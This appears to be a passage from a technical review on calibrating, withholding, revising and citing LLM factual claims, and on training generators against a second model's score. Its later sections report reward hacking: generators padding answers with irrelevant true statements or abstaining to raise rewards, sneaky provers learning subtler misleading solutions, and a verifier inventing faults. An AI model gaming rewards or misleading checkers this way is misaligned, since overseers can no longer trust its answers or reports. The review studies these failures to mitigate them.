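HALLMARK's results suggest that testing on one date isn't enough. Before testing, the developer should freeze the whole pipeline, including the splitter, the prompts, the calibration rule and any cut-offs. The share of wrong claims in the test set should match real use. To be worth running, the second model has to beat a constant score, equal to the average accuracy on the calibration set, on both the Brier score and AUROC.

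Next, the developer should break the results down by subject. Suppose claims scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time in history and 70% of the time in engineering. With equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy is 80%, so the score looks accurate even though it is wrong for both subjects. Each comparison needs many claims, because even 100 claims scored near 0.8 leave a margin of about eight points either way in the observed accuracy. At 100 claims per comparison, checking five subjects at five levels of confidence takes about 2,500 labelled claims. A smaller project could use two or three broad levels.

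To test across generators, the developer can calibrate on answers from all generators but one, test on answers from the one left out, and repeat this for each generator. If AUROC stays about the same but ECE gets worse, a fresh calibration sample may be enough. If AUROC falls too, rescaling won't help, and the second model needs new training data.

New data should include questions about events after the second model's training ended and about subjects absent from the calibration set. If the model runs on another company's servers, the developer should also regularly repeat a fixed part of the test. Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, with the same model name, prompt and settings. The share of good references it flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and the share of bad ones it caught rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. A calibration rule or cut-off fitted in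 May could have been wrong by September even if the developer had changed nothing.

If the developer uses any of these test results to adjust a cut-off, the claims used in that test become calibration data, and the next test needs new claims.

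## Deciding what to show, revise or withhold

Once each claim has a calibrated score, the system has to decide whether to show the claim, change it or leave it out. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 − *τ* points, a wrong one loses *τ*, and abstaining earns nothing, where *τ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If an answer is right with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

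*p*(1 − *τ*) − (1 − *p*)*τ* = *p* − *τ*

This is positive only when *p*, the claim's probability of being right, is greater than *τ*, so the system should show the claim in that case and withhold it otherwise. To choose *τ*, the developer has to decide how many right claims would make up for one wrong one. That number is *τ*/(1 − *τ*), which is about 5.7 when *τ* is 0.85 and about 1.2 when it is 0.55. *AA-Omniscience* gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, which corresponds to a *τ* of 0.5.

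The table applies the rule to the bridge answer. The numbers in brackets are the average points from showing each claim.

| Claim | Calibrated probability | *τ* = 0.85 | *τ* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: opened in 1932 | 0.95 | Show (0.10) | Show (0.40) |
| C2: Reyes designed it | 0.30 | Withhold (−0.55) | Withhold (−0.25) |
| C3: 40,000 vehicles a day | 0.60 | Withhold (−0.25) | Show (0.05) |
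| C4: closed for repairs in 2019 | 0.50 | Withhold (−0.35) | Withhold (−0.05) |

With the stricter threshold, the system shows one claim in four, and that claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. With the looser threshold, it shows two in four, and on average 22.5% of such claims would be wrong. The rule applies to each claim separately, so unlike conformal factuality, it doesn't limit the chance that the whole answer contains a mistake.

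It also works only if the scores are calibrated. Before calibration, C3 scored 0.55 and C4 scored 0.6. Using those scores with *τ* at 0.55, the system would have shown C4 and withheld C3, when it should have done the opposite.

### Training the generator or a separate selector

A developer could train the generator to apply this rule itself, or leave the generator unchanged and train a second model to select which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which answered short factual questions without looking anything up. They set *τ* at 0.65 and 0.85 and averaged the results.

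The starting point was a calibrated filter. The untrained model answered each question and then gave its answer a P(True) score, which logistic scaling converted into a probability. The filter showed the answer if that probability exceeded the threshold *τ*.

The trained selector replaced P(True) with a learned score. Terven and colleagues collected four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained a separate version of the model to predict, from the question and answer alone, whether the answer was right. They calibrated its scores in the same way.

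They trained the generator with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. They tried four versions, each with instructions that stated the threshold. Three used the points formula above as the reward, and the fourth used a fixed penalty regardless of the threshold.

In the table, selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those the system gives, and the score is the average number of points per question. A system that always abstained would score zero.

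| System | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Best trained generator | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |

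On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer mistakes. Most of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter showed two of 2,000 answers and the selector about 21%. At 0.65, both answered about 40%, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's.

The selector's advantage came from ranking answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779 for P(True). When Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 training labels only to rescale P(True), the results did not improve.

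On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did, but it scored below zero, so it would have done better by always abstaining. With *τ* at 0.65, a system has to be right 65% of the time to break even, but only 54% of the selector's answers were right. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and did not refit it for NQ-Open.

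Some of those apparent mistakes were grading errors, because the software accepted only answers that matched a reference. Terven and colleagues audited 150 responses. ChatGPT proposed a label for each, and one person reviewed them all. The audit found that 40 responses the software had marked wrong were right. The team chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so it doesn't show how common such errors are overall. The corrections hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, they raised its score to −0.0040, with a margin of error that includes zero, so the selector may be no worse there than always abstaining.

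The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the weaker method. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000. The generators used more computing time, with 23.7 hours for their 12 runs compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs. The generators' results also varied considerably with the random seed.

The training may not make the generator abstain more often at a higher threshold *τ*, because it compares several responses to the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, raising *τ* lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change.

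### GANDR

Trivia answers are a few words long, so a selector can accept or reject them whole. A legal answer contains many claims with citations, and a lawyer has to check each one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, built a system for such answers in which one language model takes two roles, as drafter and critic. It works as follows:

1. A keyword search finds eight passages for the question.
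2. The drafter writes an answer in five labelled parts: the conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, its application to the facts, and the conclusion again. Its instructions require a citation for every claim in the explanation and application.
3. The critic receives the question, the passages and the finished draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.
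4. A simple program checks that the five parts are in order and that neither conclusion is empty. If so, the system releases the draft with the critic's labels attached, whatever they are.
5. If the draft fails that check, the drafter tries again with the critic's instructions. After three failed rounds, the system returns the last draft marked as failed.

The critic doesn't see the drafter's reasoning because the reasoning might persuade it to accept a bad claim. A human reader wouldn't see it either. One of Qian and colleagues' comparison systems drafted, reviewed and rewrote its answers in a single context. It often altered the passage identifiers, and its review step approved the altered ones. However, Qian and colleagues didn't test GANDR with a critic that could see the reasoning, so they haven't shown how much hiding it helps.

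On 185 legal questions, GANDR had a strict accuracy of 70.8%. A single prompt to the same model, with the same five-part format and a list of self-checks, scored 59.5%. An answer counts as strictly correct if another model judges its conclusion right and every citation leads to one of the eight passages. The measure doesn't test whether the passages support the claims, so an answer could cite the page about the approach roads for C2, "Reyes designed the bridge", and still pass.

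Qian and colleagues do not attribute the higher accuracy to the critic. In 98.6% of runs, the first draft passed the format check and the system released it unchanged, and no rewritten draft passed. The drafter used the single prompt with the self-checks removed, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers did not test that prompt on its own.

Requiring the critic to verify 95% of the claims before the system would release an answer lowered strict accuracy by 22.7 points to 48.1%. The system repeatedly rewrote nearly every draft. Refusals didn't cause the drop, because the grading counted the final text even of the 92.7% of answers that the system marked as failed. The share of answers with the right conclusion also fell by 22.7 points, which suggests that rewriting damaged the conclusions as well as the citations.

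The critic is more useful for warning readers. Two people with legal training judged 148 claims without seeing the critic's labels, and agreed with each other on 131. Measured against those, 80% of the critic's flags were right, and it flagged 88% of the claims it should have flagged. But it chose the same label as they did, out of four, only 46% of the time.

The 88% is probably too high for ordinary use, because the sample contained equal numbers of claims with each label. The published figures imply that 11 of the 35 claims labeled "supported" lacked adequate support. If the critic labeled 80 of every 100 claims "supported" in ordinary use, with the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 16 bad claims and miss about 25, catching only 39% of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on 35 claims, but a reader shouldn't treat the "supported" label as proof.

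The checks roughly triple the cost. With GPT-5.4, GANDR made 13 model calls per question and cost about $10.30 for all 185 questions, compared with $3.10 for the single prompt.

### Revising a claim after checking

Rewriting did so badly in GANDR partly because the drafter wrote the whole answer again each time. A system can instead change only the part that conflicts with a source. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system of this kind:

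1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking.
2. The system searches Google for each question and picks the most relevant extract, up to four sentences long.
3. The model compares the answer that the text gives to the question with the answer in the extract.
4. If the two disagree, the model edits the text to match the extract, changing as little as possible.
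5. The system returns the edited text with up to five extracts as evidence.

In one example, the text stated that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. After finding an article that gave two hours, the system changed only the figure.

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the revised text the evidence supported, and how much of the original survived. Both matter because an editor could get perfect support by replacing the answer with any page it found. If a revision keeps the original's intent, its preservation score is

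1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the original)

The score can't fall below zero, and it is zero if the intent changes. Changing C3 from "It carries 40,000 vehicles a day" to "It carried 40,000 vehicles a day in 1998" takes nine character edits to a 32-character sentence, so the score is 1 − 9/32, or 0.72. RARR rejects an edit of more than 50 characters or more than half the original's length. Gao and colleagues report that it preserved much more of the text than earlier editing systems while significantly improving support.

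An editor like this could rewrite C2 as "Reyes designed the approach roads". It would probably leave C4 unchanged, because there is no relevant passage to contradict it. The system would still need the threshold rule to decide whether to show C4.

The method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) works without a search. One model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose mistakes, answers them, and revises the draft if it finds inconsistencies. This might catch a wrong date the model wrote by chance, but probably not one it has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that it matters most in specialized fields such as engineering.

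*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compared four methods, including RARR, and its results suggest that the choice of evidence matters more than the editing. On one set of answers from GPT-3.5, the methods' scores for how well the evidence supported them ranged from 0.285 to 0.608 before revision, presumably because the methods had found different evidence for the same answers. Revision raised the score by about 0.01 for three methods and by 0.135 for the fourth.

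Bad evidence can also turn a right claim into a wrong one. If the search finds a page about another bridge with the same name, the editor may replace 1932 with that bridge's opening date. The new claim would match its source, so a support checker would approve it, and the reader would be less likely to notice the mistake.

Deleting a claim can also make the rest of an answer misleading. Suppose an answer says that a bridge closed in 2019 and reopened in 2021. If the system removes only the reopening because its score is too low, a reader may conclude that the bridge is still closed.

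A revised claim therefore needs a new check and score. C3's score of 0.60 applies to the claim about traffic today, not to the narrower claim about 1998. The system should also compare the whole revised answer with the original, and keep the original wording if the score hasn't improved.

### Numbers, flags, links and quotations

The system then has to present its results in a form readers can use. The table shows four ways to display the problem with C2.

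| Display | What the reader sees | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "30% likely to be right" | Find out why it is low |
| Flag | "The source may not support this" | Find the source and compare it |
| Link | A link to the page about Reyes | Open the page and find the relevant sentence |
| Quotation | "Reyes designed the approach roads" | Compare it with the claim |

A confidence score shows the difference between 0.30 and 0.50, which a flag may hide. However, a flag can describe the specific problem. Readers would learn much more from separate flags for "the source contradicts the claim", "the source is from 1998" and "the search found no source" than from one warning for all three.

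A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, argues for exact quotations because people rarely make the effort to open links. In the proposed design, the system finds an original source and answers with a passage from it that is long enough to make sense alone. The system names the passage's author, and the reader can expand the quotation to see it highlighted in the full document. Fast, simple AI models check that the system has copied the quotation accurately.

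Commenters raised two main objections. One thought that AI companies restrict quotation to avoid copyright lawsuits. Another posted Claude's description of its own instructions, which limited each quotation to fewer than 15 words. A quotation that short could include the sentence about Reyes, but not much of its context.

The other objection was that quotations work only when a source already contains the answer in a suitable form. They don't help much when a user wants an explanation, a synthesis or original reasoning. The author agreed that these are most of what people want from language models. The author suggested that in those cases the model should write its explanation, check each claim against the sources, label its own inferences and keep the original passages beside the text.

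A quotation saves readers from having to click through to the source, but the post reports no test of whether they catch more mistakes this way. GopherCite showed that a genuine quotation can support a false answer, as with Red Bull's slogan about wings.

### Whether readers check

Studies of actual behaviour suggest that most readers don't click on sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in only 1% of visits. The researchers matched clicks to at most three sources per summary, so they may have missed a few. Many of the people who didn't click may have had no reason to doubt the summary.

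People click on references only a little more when they have been told to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which gives some support to showing a short passage from the source without requiring a click.

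Readers also check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify replies in 98,007 real conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or a recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The records don't show whether users opened a source or looked elsewhere. Chatbots seldom gave users anything to inspect. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address.

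A question such as "Are you sure?" normally goes back to the model that made the claim. A system with a second model could instead run a new search or show the passage it has already checked.

Readers may trust citations even without opening them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. A citation mapper that attaches the nearest page to every claim could therefore make false claims more convincing. The system should cite a page only if the support checker finds that it supports the claim.

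### Whether scores improve decisions

Confidence scores change what people do, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step in a diagram, or red shading on uncertain words.

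People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Those who saw the diagram searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without it, and clicked fewer links. Some people seem to have relied on the detailed scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%.

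These scores came from GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the answers. The researchers didn't choose them for accuracy, and they note that such scores are often too high. The study therefore shows how people react to different displays but doesn't test how they would respond to a well-calibrated second model.

Good scores may not help readers who can't act on them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A reader who sees 0.30 beside C2 and knows nothing about the bridge needs a source as well as the low score.

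Showing evidence may not be enough to change behaviour either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in answers about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the language model less when they used the display, but they did not rely on the model significantly less. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect.

With *τ* at 0.55, a cautious version of the bridge answer might read: "The bridge opened in 1932. It carried 40,000 vehicles a day in 1998." Each sentence would have a short quotation beside it and a link to the full page. A note below could explain that the source credits Reyes only with the approach roads, and that the search found nothing about a 2019 closure.

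Before adopting this display, a developer should test it on answers with known errors and count how often readers accept wrong claims and reject right ones. Measuring clicks or reported trust isn't enough, because either can change while readers keep making the same mistakes.

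## Training the generator on the second model's score

If a system keeps withholding answers with the same kinds of mistake, its developers could instead train the generator to make fewer of them, using the second model's score as the reward. GopherCite's developers did this in the last stage of training. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that don't make answers more accurate.

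If the reward is the average probability that an answer's claims are right, the bridge answer gets 0.59. Keeping C1 and dropping the other three claims raises the reward to 0.95. "The bridge opened in the twentieth century and carries traffic" might get 0.99, although it contains almost no information. A page of well-sourced facts about other bridges might also get 0.99.

### Choosing among many answers

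A developer can run into this problem without training the generator at all, by letting the second model choose from too many answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found the limit on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They built their second model, a verifier, as follows:

1. They briefly fine-tuned a generator on 7,500 of the problems.
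2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of those problems.
3. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, so some solutions with bad reasoning counted as right.
4. The verifier learned to predict the labels.

For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. When trained on the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned generator of 175 billion parameters without a verifier.

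Adding candidate solutions improved results up to about 400 candidates, and then results got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. The chance of getting at least one such solution is about 10% with 100 candidates and about 96% with 3,200. Results improved when the final answer was chosen by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

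Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the generator becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that fools the second model.

### Rewarding supported claims

Many recent studies use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The generator writes several answers to the same question.
2. The second model scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
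4. It adjusts the generator to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

The reward often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator's word probabilities.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used GRPO to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 questions. Their score came from VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against Google results. The original software took about two minutes per answer, so they rewrote it to take less than five seconds. The full reward has three parts:

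reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

*T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number that the search results support. *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over one from the untrained generator, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance, and *λ* and *μ* set the weights. The added 1 in the first part prevents division by zero but slightly favours longer answers. One supported claim out of one earns 1/2, while ten out of ten earn 10/11.

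The relevance part came from an early experiment in which someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained generator's answer to the original's.

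| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
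| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. It scored well on precision and detail by adding true, general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at precision would have picked that version. According to the paper, rewarding precision tends to shorten answers, but here the number of supported claims rose even when precision was the only reward, and the answers became less relevant instead.

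The main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision, comes from the run without the detail reward. Chen and colleagues used different models for the final evaluation than for training, which makes it less likely that the generator had merely learned to score well with one checker. But both checkers followed the VeriScore method, and no people checked the answers.

### Rewarding answers without contradictions

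*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of either 1 or 0. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with extracts from web pages that the researchers collected in advance. The answer earns 0 if it contradicts any extract, and 1 otherwise.

The page that credits Reyes with only the approach roads contradicts C2, so the whole bridge answer would score 0. C4 would not count against the answer, because the search found nothing about a closure. A generator could therefore learn to favour claims that the collected pages don't cover.

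The table compares this reward with two others for Qwen3-8B. The first column averages results on two collections of long answers. PopQA is a set of short questions about people and things, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate how often people would prefer a model's answers to reference answers.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
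|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| General quality, judged by a language model | 65.4% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10. The VeriScore reward improved accuracy but made the answers less useful. The contradiction reward did better on both accuracy and usefulness. On biographies, the average answer shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the generator stopped making were wrong.

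On PopQA, much of the improvement came from declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a score of 1. After training, the generator declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It still got about 60% of those wrong, so a system using it would need a way to find the mistakes. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the generator had not lost knowledge.

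An all-or-nothing reward strongly favors shorter answers, because every extra claim is another chance to get no reward. The penalty for drifting from the original generator has to counteract this. In one comparison, a generator trained with a penalty one-third as strong learned to give very short answers with little information.

A finer score from the same checker, on a scale of 0 to 10, did not solve the problem. The generator learned the styles that the checker overrated.

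Other rewards cover the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the right answer. *FARCA* (2026) gives 1 or −1 for the answer and the same for its format, then adds the average support for the facts in the reasoning, weighted by reliability. Reasoning with no checkable facts scores zero on that last part, so a generator gains nothing by removing all the checkable facts if their average would have been positive. It can still raise the average by removing only the doubtful ones.

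### Prover-verifier games

If the second model never changes, the generator can keep exploiting the same weakness. A developer can retrain the second model on wrong answers that it scored highly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

The generator, called the prover, has two roles. In its helpful role, it earns the most for a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. In its sneaky role, it earns the most for a convincing but incorrect solution. The verifier is a smaller model. Training alternates between them:

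1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture from the provers of earlier rounds and the known answers to the problems.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier.
3. The next round starts with a new verifier, which also learns from the latest solutions.

The aim was to make solutions easy to check. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved many problems, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. Over the rounds of the game, the verifiers became harder to fool. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, because the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. Training this way therefore produces a better checker, but also a model that is better at misleading people.

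The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss by having a solver find the answer and a separate "translator" turn the solution into one that the verifier can check. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right one so that it can avoid it. The paper proves that, at the game's equilibrium, the helpful translator stays faithful to the solver and the verifier accepts only correct answers. The proof applies to ideal players, and trained networks may not reach the equilibrium.

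### DeepSeekMath-V2

A verifier can also learn to raise its reward in the wrong way. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's faults and then scores it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. In training, its reward was higher the closer its score was to an expert's. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right low score even if it had invented the faults.

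To close it, Shao and colleagues trained a third model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It judges whether the faults listed in a report exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, and the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured that rise, so the figures aren't independent evidence that the reports improved.

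The generator had a similar weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 and explains the faults correctly, and 0 if the generator gives it full marks. The generator therefore gets more reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it.

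As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every report of a fault. A proof got a low label if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these reports, and a label of 1 if it confirmed none. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

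The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

This method works in mathematics because a proof contains nearly everything a checker needs. A careful reader can find a faulty step in the text, and 64 readings are more likely to find it than one. School problems are even easier to check because software can compare the final answer with a known one. But a sentence like "The bridge opened in 1932" contains no evidence of its own truth, so rereading it doesn't help a model check the date. Open factual questions need evidence from outside the answer, and someone has to judge whether that evidence is reliable. If the search returns a page about the wrong bridge,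 every reading of that page will support the same mistake.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Rewarding only right answers encourages models to guess, even where right answers are easy to recognize. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. They want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate public rankings instead of adding more tests for hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

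A right-or-wrong reward in training creates the same incentive. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, corrected it by having the generator state a confidence, *q*, with each answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

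*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and negative otherwise, so the generator does best by stating the true probability. It then scores *p*² on average, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose "Reyes" has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, while stating 1 scores 0.40. Choosing another name that has a 20% chance of being right and stating 0.2 scores 0.04.

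Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the first *c*, a generator could earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A logarithmic penalty, like the one used to train confidence models, is also lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the true probability, but it has no upper limit. If it replaces the squared penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

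RLCR trains a generator to attach a low confidence to a doubtful guess, not to decline to answer. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still receives an average reward of 0.01, slightly more than an answer that is certain to be wrong. The rest of the system has to decide whether to show the guess.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also trained a separate confidence model of the same size on answers from a generator rewarded only for correctness.

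| System | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same generator with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty that the generator produces before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and replies were less than half as long. On other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is still poor, and the generator sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

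### Confidence for each sentence

A single confidence value suits a short answer, but not a long one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to write a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model gives each sentence a factuality score *f*. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a sentence with confidence *c* earns an amount proportional to

1 + [*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)] / *R*

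where *R* is a fixed constant. The logarithms make confident mistakes very costly. They also leave the gap that Damani and colleagues warn about, since a false sentence marked 0 earns as much as a true one marked 10. Zhang and colleagues deliberately don't penalize false sentences as long as their confidence is low, and rely on extra rewards, such as one for informative answers, to maintain quality.

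They also trained a version that needs no fact-checker during reinforcement learning. It learns from pairs of identical answers, one with the fact-checker's scores as its confidence values and one with random wrong values. They report better calibration than methods that compare several sampled answers, at about 20 times the speed. They tested two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

The first sentence of the bridge answer contains C1 and C2, which have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30. If the sentence had only one probability, the reader couldn't tell which of the two to doubt.

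### Learning from the spread of answers

The label "right" or "wrong" reveals little about how uncertain a generator should have been. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace it with a graded target:

1. The generator answers each training question several times.
2. Software measures how widely the answers spread in meaning, with a relative of semantic entropy.
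3. Logistic scaling converts the spread into a probability that the answer is wrong.
4. The generator learns to state that probability, earning more the closer it comes.

The researchers kept the answers fixed and trained only the estimate of uncertainty, so the reward couldn't make the answers shorter or vaguer. After training, the model no longer needs repeated samples. They compared their target with a Brier reward that used right-or-wrong labels. On trivia and search questions, expected calibration error was 7.2% with their target and 15.7% with the Brier reward. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, it was 3.2% with their target and 33.3% with the Brier reward.

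The new target did not help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.815 on the trivia and search questions, slightly below the 0.834 for the Brier reward, and the two were almost equal on GSM8K. If a generator always names the same wrong designer, its answers don't vary, so this method would teach it to be confident in that answer. The experiment also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model.

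### Whether the generator still needs a second model

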